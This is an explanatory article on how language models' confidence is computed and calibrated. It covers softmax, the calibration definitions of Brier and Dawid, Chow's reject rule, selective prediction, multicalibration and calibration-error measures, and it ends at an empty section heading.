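# Confidence and calibration in pre-trained language models, and why confidence is used as a measure of trust

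## What a model's confidence is and what calibration means

A language model is a computer program that predicts text by assigning a probability to every word that could come next in a passage. This ability is enough for it to answer questions, sort documents or hold a conversation. Because the model calculates its answers from probabilities, it can also give each answer a confidence, which is the probability it assigns to that answer being correct. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80 percent of the answers it gives with 80 percent confidence are correct. Users want models to be calibrated because confidence is an obvious way to decide which answers to accept, check or discard.

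### From text to probabilities

Before a model processes a passage, software splits it into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The model then computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. A function called softmax converts the logits into probabilities. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all the results, so that the outputs are positive and sum to one.

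Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, illustrate this with the words "So long and thanks for" and a vocabulary of four words. Logits of 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. To write text, the program picks a token, adds it to the passage and repeats the calculation.

The same arithmetic works for labels. Suppose a model sorts film reviews into positive, neutral and negative, and gives one review logits of 2, 1 and 0.

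| Label | Logit | e to the power of the logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 |
| Neutral | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 |
| Negative | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 |

The third column adds up to 11.11, and 7.39 divided by 11.11 is 0.67. So the model picks "positive" with confidence 0.67.

The probabilities depend only on the differences between the logits, so logits of 102, 101 and 100 would give exactly the same probabilities. Doubling the original logits to 4, 2 and 0 leaves "positive" as the model's answer but raises its confidence to 0.87. Because the size of the gaps changes the confidence without changing the answer, a model can choose the right answer with a badly wrong confidence.

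The scores depend on the model's weights, which are the many adjustable numbers inside it that are set by training. In pre-training, developers run the model over an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, and keep adjusting the weights to raise the probability the model gives to the token that came next. The penalty at each step is minus the natural logarithm of that probability. If the next word was "all", a model that gave it a probability of 0.44 incurs a penalty of 0.82, while a model that gave it 0.08 incurs a penalty of 2.5. A model with only this training is a base model. Fine-tuning continues the training on examples of a particular task, such as reviews with their labels. Developers train a chat model further to answer users, typically first on instructions paired with good responses and then on pairs of responses in which people have marked the better one.

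### Reading confidence off a model

Confidence is easy to obtain from a fine-tuned classifier. Developers take a pre-trained model such as BERT, add a final layer with one score per label, and train it on labelled examples. The softmax over those scores gives the confidence directly, as in the film review. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) calls this a reasonable reading of the softmax probability for classification, and notes that most calibration research in deep learning has been limited to classification.

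A model that writes text has no such layer. It assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and most of those tokens are irrelevant to the question. The probability of the right answer may also be spread over several phrasings, such as "Washington", "George Washington" and longer ones. Lettered multiple-choice questions avoid both problems because each option is a single token. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), a study from the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of a question about the first president of the United States, with Barack Obama as option A, George Washington as B and Michael Jackson as C. The prompt ends with the word "Answer", so a letter is the natural continuation. A researcher can look up the logits of the option letters and apply softmax to those alone to get the model's confidence in each option. *Mind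 the Gap* (2025) describes this procedure for 15 models.

A model's confidence in a multiple-choice answer depends on how it is calculated. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) computes it both as the raw probability of the chosen letter and as that probability rescaled so that the valid letters sum to one. Suppose a model puts 0.60 on B, 0.10 on the other letters together, and 0.30 on tokens that are not answer letters, such as a line break or the start of a sentence. Its confidence in B is 0.60 by the first method and 0.86 by the second. Neither method works for a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, because both use the probabilities for the first token, which is then part of the reasoning.

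*Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026) scores each complete answer by how likely the model makes its text, applies softmax to the scores, and uses the largest resulting value as the confidence. The study also tries the gap between the two largest values, which is a little over 0.4 for the film review. The gap shows how strongly the model favors its top answer over the next one, but it is hard to interpret as the chance of being right, because it is zero when two answers tie at 0.5 each.

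These numbers are probabilities in the sense that they are positive and sum to one. Softmax guarantees this for any scores, even random ones, but it can't guarantee that an answer given a probability of 0.67 has a 67 percent chance of being correct. Yang and colleagues point out that token probabilities reflect the training objective and how plausible an answer is as text, and plausible text can be false. To find out whether the probabilities are accurate, we have to check the answers.

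### What calibration means

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the definition that most later work uses. A model is perfectly calibrated if

P(answer correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1.

A model is calibrated if, for every p, it is correct on a share p of the questions on which its confidence is p. Of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be correct. It is not enough for average confidence to equal average accuracy. Suppose a model gives half its answers with confidence 0.5 and half with confidence 1.0, and gets 75 percent right in both groups. Both averages are 0.75, but the model is underconfident in the first group and overconfident in the second, and anyone who relied on the answers it gave with confidence 1.0 would be wrong a quarter of the time.

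The definition covers only the answer the model picks. Kadavath and colleagues often plot the probabilities of the rejected options as well. For a calibrated model, options given a probability of 0.24 should then be correct 24 percent of the time.

The idea comes from weather forecasting and is much older than language models. A forecast of a 30 percent chance of rain is hard to grade because neither rain nor sunshine proves it wrong. Brier worked on this problem at the US Weather Bureau, and his 1950 paper, *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, cited articles from as early as 1906 and 1920 on expressing forecasts as numbers. Brier proposed the score that is now named after him. He also grouped 85 rain forecasts by their stated probability and compared each group with how often it had rained. The stated probabilities were related to how often it rained, but the forecaster's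 scale needed adjusting.

In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), the statistician Dawid put the criterion in the form people still quote: of the events to which a forecaster assigns a probability of 30 percent, 30 percent should occur in the long run. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) still cites this article for its definition. Dawid stressed that the criterion doesn't require a "true" probability of rain on a particular day, which may not be a meaningful notion. The criterion can therefore be applied to language models answering factual questions. Whether George Washington was the first president is not a matter of chance, but we can still measure how often a model is right when it answers such questions with confidence 0.8.

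Dawid's main result concerns a forecaster who learns each outcome before making the next forecast, and whose probabilities obey the rules of probability theory. Dawid proved that such a forecaster must be certain of being well calibrated in the long run, however poor the record so far. Dawid thought this was a serious problem for the theory that treats those rules as the standard of rational belief. In practice, it means that probabilities that are consistent with each other are no evidence of calibration, so anyone evaluating a forecaster has to compare the forecasts with outcomes.

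A single outcome can't show whether a model is calibrated. If the review in the example is positive, that is consistent with a confidence of 0.67, 0.99 or 0.40. Calibration is a property of a set of predictions, and small sets are not much better than single answers for measuring it. If a perfectly calibrated model gives ten unrelated answers with confidence 0.8, it will get exactly eight right only about 30 percent of the time. With 100 such answers, the number right will usually fall somewhere between 72 and 88. Confidence values also vary continuously, so few answers share exactly the same value, and researchers have to group answers with similar confidence before they can compare confidence with accuracy.

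Calibration also depends on the set of questions used to measure it. Suppose a model gives 100 answers with confidence 0.8, half on geography and half on law, and gets 48 of the geography questions and 32 of the law questions right. It is right on 80 of the 100 questions, which matches its confidence exactly. But a lawyer who asks it similar law questions would get answers with confidence 0.8 that are right only 64 percent of the time. The formal definition of calibration takes the probability over a population of questions and correct answers, so a claim that a model is calibrated means little until the reader knows which population was used.

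### Calibration and accuracy

A model can be calibrated without being useful. Dawid's example is a forecaster who gives the long-term frequency of rain as the forecast every day. This forecaster is calibrated but provides no information beyond the historical average. A language model would do the same if it picked at random among four answer options and reported a confidence of 0.25 each time. A model can also be very accurate but poorly calibrated, for example if it is right 95 percent of the time but reports a confidence of 0.6.

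In real systems, a more accurate model can also be less well calibrated. Guo and colleagues compared a five-layer image classifier of a 1990s design with a 110-layer one on the same set of pictures. The 110-layer network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy, while the five-layer network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy.

Higher accuracy does not always come with worse calibration. Kadavath and colleagues tested language models of several sizes, up to 52 billion weights, on BIG-Bench, a large collection of varied tasks. They found no noticeable correlation between accuracy and calibration across tasks, but larger models were both more capable and better calibrated. Accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether a model has either good or poor calibration, so one has to measure both.

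### Two kinds of uncertainty

Even a perfectly calibrated model may have low confidence either because it lacks a fact or because the question has no settled answer. The first is called epistemic uncertainty and the second, which is inherent in the question, aleatoric uncertainty. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) is the usual reference on both. More training data can supply missing knowledge, but it can't remove aleatoric uncertainty. Yang and colleagues give the example of a fair coin, where no extra data will let a model predict heads with a probability better than 50 percent.

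A single confidence number mixes the two. The earlier review, with probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, may be full of slang that was rare in the training text, and any reader who knew the slang would see that it was positive. Or it may be so lukewarm that of 100 human readers, 67 would call it positive, 24 neutral and 9 negative. In the second case, 0.67 is the best confidence anyone could give, and further training wouldn't improve it. A calibration test can't distinguish the two cases, because it only checks how often answers with a confidence of 0.67 are right.

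Confidence is even harder to interpret for open questions. *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes questions that have several correct answers, such as "Name an animal that lives in the desert", from questions that are ambiguous. If a question has N equally good answers and the model spreads its probability evenly over them, each gets 1/N. With ten suitable animals, the model's confidence is 0.1, even though its answer is certain to be right. Ambiguous questions tend to make models overconfident. The models in the study rarely asked what the user meant, and instead chose one interpretation and answered it with apparent confidence.

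To measure the effect, the researchers wrote 539 questions of each type and tested 16 methods of estimating uncertainty on five models. They scored each method on how well it identified bad answers, with 0 meaning no better than chance and 1 meaning perfect. The plain probability of the answer's text scored 0.58 on clear questions with one correct answer, 0.42 on questions with several correct answers, and 0.44 on a mixture of clear and ambiguous questions, where any answer to an ambiguous question counted as an error. All 16 methods did worse in the last two settings than in the first. The study tested chat models such as GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 and left out models that reason at length before answering, so the exact figures may not apply to newer systems. The 1/N problem should still apply to them because it follows from the arithmetic.

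The line between the two kinds of uncertainty is also less firm than the definitions suggest. Ambiguity in a question looks aleatoric, but the user can often clear it up in one sentence. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) argues that whether uncertainty is reducible depends heavily on what one counts as knowledge. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) tested its diagnoses by rewriting uncertain questions to remove the ambiguity and measuring uncertainty again. Uncertainty fell most for questions diagnosed as ambiguous and least where the model lacked knowledge. In one test on a small Llama 3 model, it fell by 37 percent for the questions diagnosed as ambiguous, so much of the uncertainty remained after rewording.

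Separating the sources of uncertainty seems worth the effort. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports that uncertainty predicts errors better when combined with information about whether a question is ambiguous. However, its trained models need examples labelled as ambiguous or clear, and many fields have no such examples.

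## Why confidence is used to decide how far to trust an answer

The main argument for treating confidence as a measure of trust is that it helps people decide whether to rely on a model's answer or check it first. Checking takes time or money, so it is worthwhile only when the answer is likely enough to be wrong. If the model is calibrated, its confidence shows how likely that is.

### The threshold rule

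Suppose that relying on a wrong answer costs E and relying on a right one costs nothing. A human check costs R and always finds the right answer. If an answer is right with probability p, relying on it costs E(1 − p) on average, while checking it costs R. So relying on the answer is cheaper when

p > 1 − R/E.

Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, derived this rule for pattern recognition systems that can reject an input instead of classifying it. Later work often sets the cost of an error to 1 and uses c for the cost of rejecting an input. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states the rule as rejecting an input when the highest probability is 1 − c or less. Here c equals R/E, so the two versions are the same, and only the ratio of the costs matters.

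Suppose a wrong answer costs E = 100 and a check costs R = 5, so the threshold for accepting an answer is 0.95. The user accepts an answer given with confidence 0.97, expecting an average cost of 3. But if the model is right only 85 percent of the time at that level of confidence, accepting costs 15 on average, while a check would have cost 5. Over a thousand such answers, the user loses 10,000 more than they would have by checking, because the rule is correct but the model's confidence is too high.

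Underconfidence also costs money, but less than overconfidence when errors cost far more than checks. If a model reports 0.90 and is right 99 percent of the time, the user pays 5 for a check when relying on the answer would have cost 1 on average. A needless check wastes at most R, or 5, whereas accepting an answer that needed a check can waste up to E − R, or 95. Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2022) measure underconfidence and overconfidence separately in *A Close Look into the Calibration of Pre-trained Language Models*, using a model's average confidence on its right answers and on its wrong ones.

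The rule also works as a score. For a threshold τ, *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) gives a system 1 − τ points for a right answer, −τ for a wrong one, and 0 for declining to answer. If p is the probability that the answer is right, the expected score for answering is p − τ, so answering scores better than declining only when p is above τ. With τ = 0.95, a right answer earns 0.05 points and a wrong one loses 0.95. These are the costs from the example divided by 100, because a right answer saves the 5 for a check and a wrong one costs 95 more than a check.

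The researchers applied this score to Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion weights, on 2,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA. They measured the model's confidence by asking it whether its own answer was true and comparing the logits for "True" and "False". A filter using this raw confidence released answers to 71 percent of the questions, and 36 percent of those answers were wrong. Its average score over thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85 was −0.075, so declining every question would have been better. The researchers then rescaled the confidence using 500 other questions. With the rescaled confidence, the filter released answers to only 20 percent of the questions, 23 percent of those answers were wrong, and its score rose to +0.024. Rescaling kept the answers in the same order of confidence, so the gain came only from changing which ones cleared the threshold.

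### Imperfect checks, stronger models and other evidence

Checks sometimes fail. If the checker ends up with the right answer with probability q, the expected cost of checking is R + E(1 − q), and relying on the model is cheaper when p > q − R/E. With the costs above, the threshold falls to 0.93 if the checker is right 98 percent of the time, and to 0.85 if the checker is right 90 percent of the time.

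The same formula applies to routing, in which a cheaper model answers first and a stronger one takes over when confidence is low. R is then the price of calling the stronger model, and q is its accuracy. Using one value of q for every question probably makes routing look better than it is, because questions that are hard for a small model tend to be hard for a large one too. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which tests how well 15 models state their own confidence, lists routing among the uses of reliable confidence, along with human review, declining to answer and using extra computation only on questions that need it. Guo and colleagues give the medical example of a system that diagnoses disease, which should hand the patient over to a doctor when its confidence is low.

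Accepting or rejecting the whole of a long answer is a crude choice. In *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models*, Abbasli, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that a response may contain four claims, three of them correct. A confidence of 0.7 for the whole response doesn't help the reader find the incorrect one. Their method splits the response into short claims and gives each its own confidence, so that a user can accept some claims, reject others, look for evidence or refer a doubtful claim to a person.

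A probability can also be combined with other evidence, which an answer alone can't. Guo and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that should rely more on its other sensors when its camera network can't predict with confidence whether the road is clear. Suppose a model gives an answer with confidence 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1, and a database search then finds a match. If such matches are three times as common for right answers as for wrong ones, the odds become 12 to 1, a probability of 0.92. This assumes that the search and the model make their mistakes independently and that the model is calibrated. If the model is right only 60 percent of the time when it reports 0.8, the combined probability should be 0.82.

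### Selective prediction

In selective prediction, a model answers only when its confidence exceeds a threshold. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea from Chow through work on classifiers around 2010 to current methods for language models. Researchers describe the results by coverage, the share of questions the model answers, and risk, the share of those answers that are wrong.

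If we sort 100 answers by confidence into four groups of 25, a strict threshold releases only the group with the highest confidence. Lowering the threshold adds the other groups one at a time.

| Group added | Right answers in the group | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most confident 25 | 24 | 25% | 4% |
| Next 25 | 22 | 50% | 8% |
| Next 25 | 18 | 75% | 15% |
| Least confident 25 | 11 | 100% | 25% |

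The risk–coverage curve plots risk against coverage. If confidence had nothing to do with correctness, the curve would be flat at 25 percent, and refusing to answer some questions would not lower the risk. The area under the curve summarizes a method's performance in one number, where lower is better.

A single figure can mislead when two models answer different shares of the questions. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, compare a model that answers 5 percent of questions and gets 99 percent of those right with one that answers 80 percent and gets 90 percent of those right. The first gives wrong answers to only 0.05 percent of all questions, against 8 percent for the second, but it also gives right answers to only about 5 percent, against 72 percent. These figures don't show which model is better at choosing which questions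 to leave unanswered, because the second might also be 99 percent right on the 5 percent it is most confident about. A fair comparison holds coverage (the share of questions answered) equal for both models and compares their risk (the share of those answers that are wrong).

The curve also depends on where the confidence comes from. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compares the average log-probability of an answer's tokens with a self-check in which the same model judges its answer. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the self-check cut a small Qwen model's error rate at 50 percent coverage from 46 to 32 percent. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions, a larger Qwen model's error rate at 80 percent coverage was 40 percent with the self-check and 38 percent with the total log-probability of the answer. So a self-check can be worth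 the extra computation on one kind of question, but on another it can do worse than a measure that needs no extra computation.

One way to choose a point on the risk–coverage curve is Chow's rule, which starts from the costs and needs a calibrated confidence. The other is to start from an error rate the organisation can tolerate, say 5 percent of released answers. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) measures the error rate at each possible threshold on questions with known answers, adds a margin for sampling error, and chooses the most permissive threshold that still meets the target. This works with any score that ranks answers sensibly, calibrated or not, but the threshold is tied to one target and one population of questions. Abbasli and colleagues also note that rescaling the confidence doesn't change the risk–coverage curve,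 since the order of the answers stays the same.

Telling a model the penalty for errors and letting it decide when not to answer has worked poorly. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), models kept answering hard questions as the announced penalty rose, and their average scores fell far below zero. Explicitly instructing them to use their confidence to avoid the penalty changed almost nothing. Prompt wording can greatly affect how often a model declines to answer, for reasons unrelated to penalties. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), GPT-4o declined 72 percent of the questions in a factual test under a cautiously worded prompt and 35 percent under a neutral one.

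Developers can also train a model to decline, by rewarding it for right answers and penalising it for wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues tested a leading method, TruthRL, on three open models and three sets of factual questions. They trained each model with three different rewards for declining, which should have made some versions more cautious than others. In eight of the nine combinations of model and question set, coverage varied by less than five percentage points across the three rewards. They then trained the same models only for accuracy and used an external confidence threshold to decide when to decline. With a good source of confidence, risk was 1.5 points lower on average than with TruthRL at the same coverage, although TruthRL did better in 10 of the 27 comparisons. A user can also move the external threshold without retraining the model. The models tested had 7 or 8 billion weights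 and were far weaker than the best current systems, and larger ones may respond better to training with TruthRL.

### Opaque models and readable numbers

Other reasons for using confidence don't depend on explicit costs. In *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, Desai and Durrett (2020) begin with the criticism that neural networks are black boxes. Pre-trained models such as BERT pass text through many layers of interacting components, and nobody can easily tell why they chose a particular label. Desai and Durrett argue that a calibrated model at least indicates when it is likely to be wrong, even if its workings remain obscure. This is a limited substitute for an explanation, because a confidence of 0.6 indicates that an error is fairly likely but doesn't identify what might have gone wrong.

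Guo and colleagues add that people have a natural intuition for probabilities, citing psychology research from 1996, and that good confidence estimates therefore help to establish trust with users. Their experiments involved no users, so this is an assumption that has to be tested with people. The decision argument doesn't depend on this assumption, because software can apply a threshold without any intuition.

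### What the argument assumes

The threshold rule can work without perfect calibration. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) notes that if the threshold is 0.8, the decision is the same whether the true probability is above 0.88 or above 0.96. A model that reports 0.99 and is right 96 percent of the time is miscalibrated, but a user with a threshold of 0.95 would accept its answers at either value. Miscalibration does harm when the reported confidence and the true probability are on opposite sides of the threshold.

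The confidence threshold for trusting an answer depends on how serious a mistake would be for the user. One model may serve both a student preparing for a quiz and a lawyer preparing a court filing, and the developer can't know every user's threshold in advance. For the model's confidence scores to serve all of them, the scores have to be accurate across the whole range.

Confidence also has to vary with correctness. A model that assigns a confidence of 0.8 to every answer may be calibrated, but a user who checks any answer below 0.95 would have to check them all.

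The assumption that fails most easily is that calibration holds for the kind of question the user is asking. Terven and colleagues rescaled a filter on TriviaQA, then applied it unchanged to NQ-Open, a set of factual questions that people had typed into a search engine. If the filter had still been calibrated, every answer released at a threshold of 0.65 would have had at least a 65 percent chance of being right, but only 37 percent were marked right. The grading required an exact match with a listed answer, and a review of 150 responses from both question sets found 40 correct ones marked as wrong. But strict grading can't account for the whole difference between the two sets, because 77 percent of the answers released on TriviaQA were marked right under the same grading and threshold.

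### Averages that hide different topics

Calibration can fail for particular kinds of questions even when the population of questions hasn't changed. The model in the earlier example was calibrated at a confidence of 0.8, but it was right on 96 percent of the geography questions and only 64 percent of the law questions. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point with questions about US state capitals and requests for academic citations in a branch of mathematics.

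Under the threshold rule, if an error carries a loss of 100 and a check carries a loss of 25, the threshold is 0.75 and the user accepts all the answers. The expected loss from relying on an answer is 4 for geography but 36 for law, so checking the law answers would have been better. If a check carries a loss of 10 instead, the threshold is 0.90 and the user checks everything, although relying on the geography answers would have a lower expected loss. In both cases, using one confidence for both topics leads to the wrong decision about one of them.

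*Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026) studied Qwen3-8B, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. On computer security questions where confidence was between 70 and 80 percent, average confidence closely matched accuracy, at 76.1 and 74.7 percent. But accuracy was 50.0 percent when the written reasoning had considered several plausible answers and 90.6 percent for the other 53 answers, even though average confidence was about 76 percent in both groups. The groups are small, but a 40-point difference is hard to attribute to chance.

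The standard reply to this problem is multicalibration. It requires

P(answer correct | confidence = p, question in group g) = p

for every p and for every group g in a chosen collection. The groups can overlap, so that one question may count as both "mathematics" and "high-school level". This makes the correction harder, because adjusting the confidence for one group can disturb another. The usual algorithm therefore works in small steps. It compares confidence with accuracy for every combination of a group and a confidence level, picks the combination with the largest squared gap, weighted by how many answers it contains, and moves the confidence of those answers to their observed accuracy. Then it looks again. Every step reduces the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, so the process ends after a limited number of steps.

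To form the groups, Detommaso and colleagues either clustered questions of similar meaning or had a language model answer yes-or-no questions about each one, such as whether it was ambiguous. They then measured the mean squared gap between confidence and accuracy on each subject of MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, and averaged it over several models. On law questions this error fell from 0.126 to 0.009, which means the typical gap shrank from about 36 percentage points to 9. However, a simple rescaling that ignored groups reached 0.010. On religion questions, another correction without groups had a lower error than their best multicalibration method, at 0.033 against 0.064. Most of the improvement in this experiment therefore came from correcting general miscalibration rather than from using groups.

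Fedorova and colleagues found a clearer benefit from using groups. On MMLU, the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome was 0.137 with an ordinary correction, 0.127 with topic groups, and 0.112 when they added groups based on the written reasoning, such as whether it expressed uncertainty. Across four sets of questions, adding the reasoning groups cut this error by 4.5 to 15 percent compared with topic groups alone. The choice of groups seems to matter more than whether groups are used at all.

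A simpler option is to leave the confidence unchanged and adjust the threshold. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the probabilities are inaccurate, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. In the two-topic example, this would mean a stricter threshold for law than for geography.

Both replies work only for groups that someone has defined, and both need answers from each group that have been marked right or wrong. Dividing the data into finer groups leaves fewer examples in each for estimating accuracy, so the corrections start to fit noise. Detommaso and colleagues also warn that their guarantees hold only for questions like those in the data used for the correction, and not for prompts designed to mislead the model.

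### Whether the model's own confidence is the right signal

Some researchers object that a model's own probabilities are poor evidence of its mistakes, since the calculation that produced a wrong answer also produced the confidence in it. In *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018) proposed using the training data instead. Their method first discards training examples that lie far from others of their class. It then measures the distance from the new input to the nearest remaining example of the predicted class, and to the nearest remaining example of any other class. The trust score is the second distance divided by the first. If the distances are 2 and 6, the score is 3, and the prediction looks safe because the input lies much closer to the predicted class than to any other. A score below 1 means that some other class is closer.

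On a range of standard datasets, the trust score identified right and wrong classifications more precisely than the classifiers' own confidence did. The advantage shrank on harder image datasets, where each input consists of many numbers and distances between inputs are less informative. The score also needs labelled training examples and a fixed set of classes, so it is hard to apply to a chat model that writes free text. Because it is a ratio and not a probability, it can't be used in Chow's rule until someone has measured how often answers with a given score are right.

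Newer work also uses an outside judge, but trains it on answers already marked right or wrong. Chen and colleagues trained a separate model to predict whether a classifier's answers were correct, then trained the classifier to judge itself on the same data, and got comparable results. They concluded that the benefit comes from learning from marked answers, not from any special access a model has to its own reliability. Terven and colleagues trained a second version of Qwen3-14B to judge the original's answers. On TriviaQA, this judge released answers to 31 percent of the questions, and 14.5 percent of those answers were wrong. When the original model's own rescaled confidence was used instead, 20 percent of the questions got answers, and 23 percent of those were wrong.

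How much is lost by using the model's own signals depends on the signal. Zhang and colleagues took the questions that each method left unanswered and measured what share the original model would have got wrong. The share was 59 percent for the plain log-probability of the answer and 85 percent for a measure of how far several sampled answers agree in meaning, which was about the same as for TruthRL. When the researchers trained a Llama model for accuracy, its own signals often became much worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, but a small classifier fitted to its internal activations after the training still separated them well.

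According to *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, the confidence a model states in words is more closely related to whether it goes on to answer or decline than to whether its answer is true. This effect was considerably weaker for confidence calculated from token probabilities.

These findings are a good reason to be careful about where a confidence estimate comes from, but the threshold rule still applies. An outside judge's estimate of the chance that an answer is right replaces p in the formula, and it needs to be calibrated for the same reasons. Outside judges also have the same trouble with new kinds of question. On NQ-Open, the judge that Terven and colleagues trained did better than the model's own confidence but still scored slightly below a system that declined every question.

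### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is a user's willingness to rely on a system, while trustworthiness is whether the system deserves that reliance. A user can trust a system too much, for example by accepting every answer from an overconfident legal assistant, or too little, by checking every answer that a calibrated model gives with confidence 0.99 even when errors would do little harm. Calibrated confidence is useful because it helps users decide which answers to rely on and which to check. This can lower their overall trust or raise it. Showing users the confidence doesn't guarantee that they will use it this way.

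Calibration is also only one part of trustworthiness. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) covers uncertainty alongside explainability and the ability to cope with new situations, and also counts fairness, privacy and security as core parts of the field. A perfectly calibrated model could still reveal private medical records from its training data. In one of the book's examples, ten AI doctors diagnose a patient with stomach cancer and advise starting chemotherapy. According to the book, most people would probably want to see the cancer pointed out on the scan before they agreed, and a confidence of 0.97 wouldn't show them where it was.

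## Reliability diagrams and calibration error

To check a model's calibration, researchers group its graded answers by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. They plot the comparison in a reliability diagram and usually also summarize it as a single number, a calibration error. That number depends heavily on how they group the answers and how many they have.

### Building a reliability diagram

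Błasiok and Nakkiran (2024), in *Smooth ECE*, trace the method to tables that meteorologists drew up around 1920. Later authors turned the tables into plots, and a series of machine learning papers, including the one by Guo and colleagues, made the plots popular in that field. Building one takes four steps:

1. Collect a set of answers, note the confidence of each, and mark each one right or wrong.
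2. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into intervals called bins, for example ten bins of width 0.1, and put each answer in the bin that contains its confidence.
3. Calculate the mean confidence and the accuracy of the answers in each bin.
4. Plot one point or bar per bin, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis.

A perfectly calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, apart from chance variation. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence.

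Suppose a model gives ten answers. Five have confidence 0.9, and four of those are right. The other five have confidence 0.6, and two of those are right.

| Bin | Answers | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence 0.6 | 5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | +0.2 |
| Confidence 0.9 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.8 | +0.1 |

Both points lie below the diagonal, so the model was overconfident at both levels on these ten answers.

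Guo and colleagues warn that a basic diagram doesn't show how many answers each bin contains, so a point far from the diagonal may represent three answers or three thousand. They print a histogram of the confidence values above each diagram. Abbasli and colleagues show the same information in the diagram itself by coloring each bar according to its share of the answers and printing the percentage.

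### Four measures of the gap

The most common summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), which Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht proposed in 2015. If n is the total number of answers and n_b the number in bin b, then

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy of b − mean confidence of b|,

where the sum runs over all the bins. In the example each bin holds half the answers, so ECE is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.15.

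The maximum calibration error is the largest gap in any bin:

maximum calibration error = max |accuracy of b − mean confidence of b|.

The maximum calibration error in the example is 0.2. Guo and colleagues suggest this measure for high-risk uses, where the worst case matters more than the average. But a nearly empty bin can determine the result. If one answer out of a thousand is alone in its bin with confidence 0.35 and happens to be right, the maximum calibration error is at least 0.65.

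Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, mostly use the root-mean-square calibration error:

root-mean-square error = √( Σ (n_b / n) × (accuracy of b − mean confidence of b)² ).

For the ten answers, the root-mean-square calibration error is √(0.5 × 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.01), or about 0.158. Squaring gives large gaps more weight, so this measure is never smaller than ECE when both use the same bins.

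The signed gap needs no bins at all:

signed gap = mean confidence − accuracy.

The signed gap here is 0.75 − 0.60 = +0.15, where the plus sign means overconfidence. It equals ECE because both bins are overconfident. If all five answers at 0.9 had been right, that bin would have been underconfident by 0.1. ECE would still be 0.15, but the signed gap would fall to +0.05. ffrench-Constant and colleagues report both measures, so readers can see whether a model is mostly overconfident or mostly underconfident.

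All four measures are zero for Dawid's forecaster, who gives the long-term frequency of rain every day.

### Errors that cancel within a bin

In its exact form, ECE is the average of |P(correct | confidence = p) − p| over the individual confidence values. Binning approximates this average but underestimates it when a bin contains both overconfident and underconfident answers, because the two kinds of error offset each other when the bin is averaged.

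*Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues, 2019) gives an extreme example with 1,000 answers. The model gives 450 of them with confidence 0.52, and all are wrong. It gives the other 550 with confidence 0.58, and all are right. With ten equal-width bins, every answer falls in the bin from 0.5 to 0.6. That bin has a mean confidence of 0.553 and an accuracy of 0.55, so ECE is 0.003. If the two groups were in separate bins, ECE would be 0.465.

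Kumar and colleagues proved that this kind of failure is possible with any set of bins. For each set, they constructed a case in which the binned error is 0 and the true error is at least 0.49. They also proved that, with unlimited data, the binned error is never higher than the true error.

They then looked for the effect in a real image classifier, which was right 64 percent of the time on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. After correcting its confidence, they measured the root-mean-square error on 25,000 pictures. The error was about 0.02 with 15 bins, the number Guo and colleagues had used, and at least twice as high with more bins. Using more bins also leaves fewer pictures in each, which adds noise and raises the measured error, so hidden miscalibration may not explain the whole increase.

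### Where to put the boundaries

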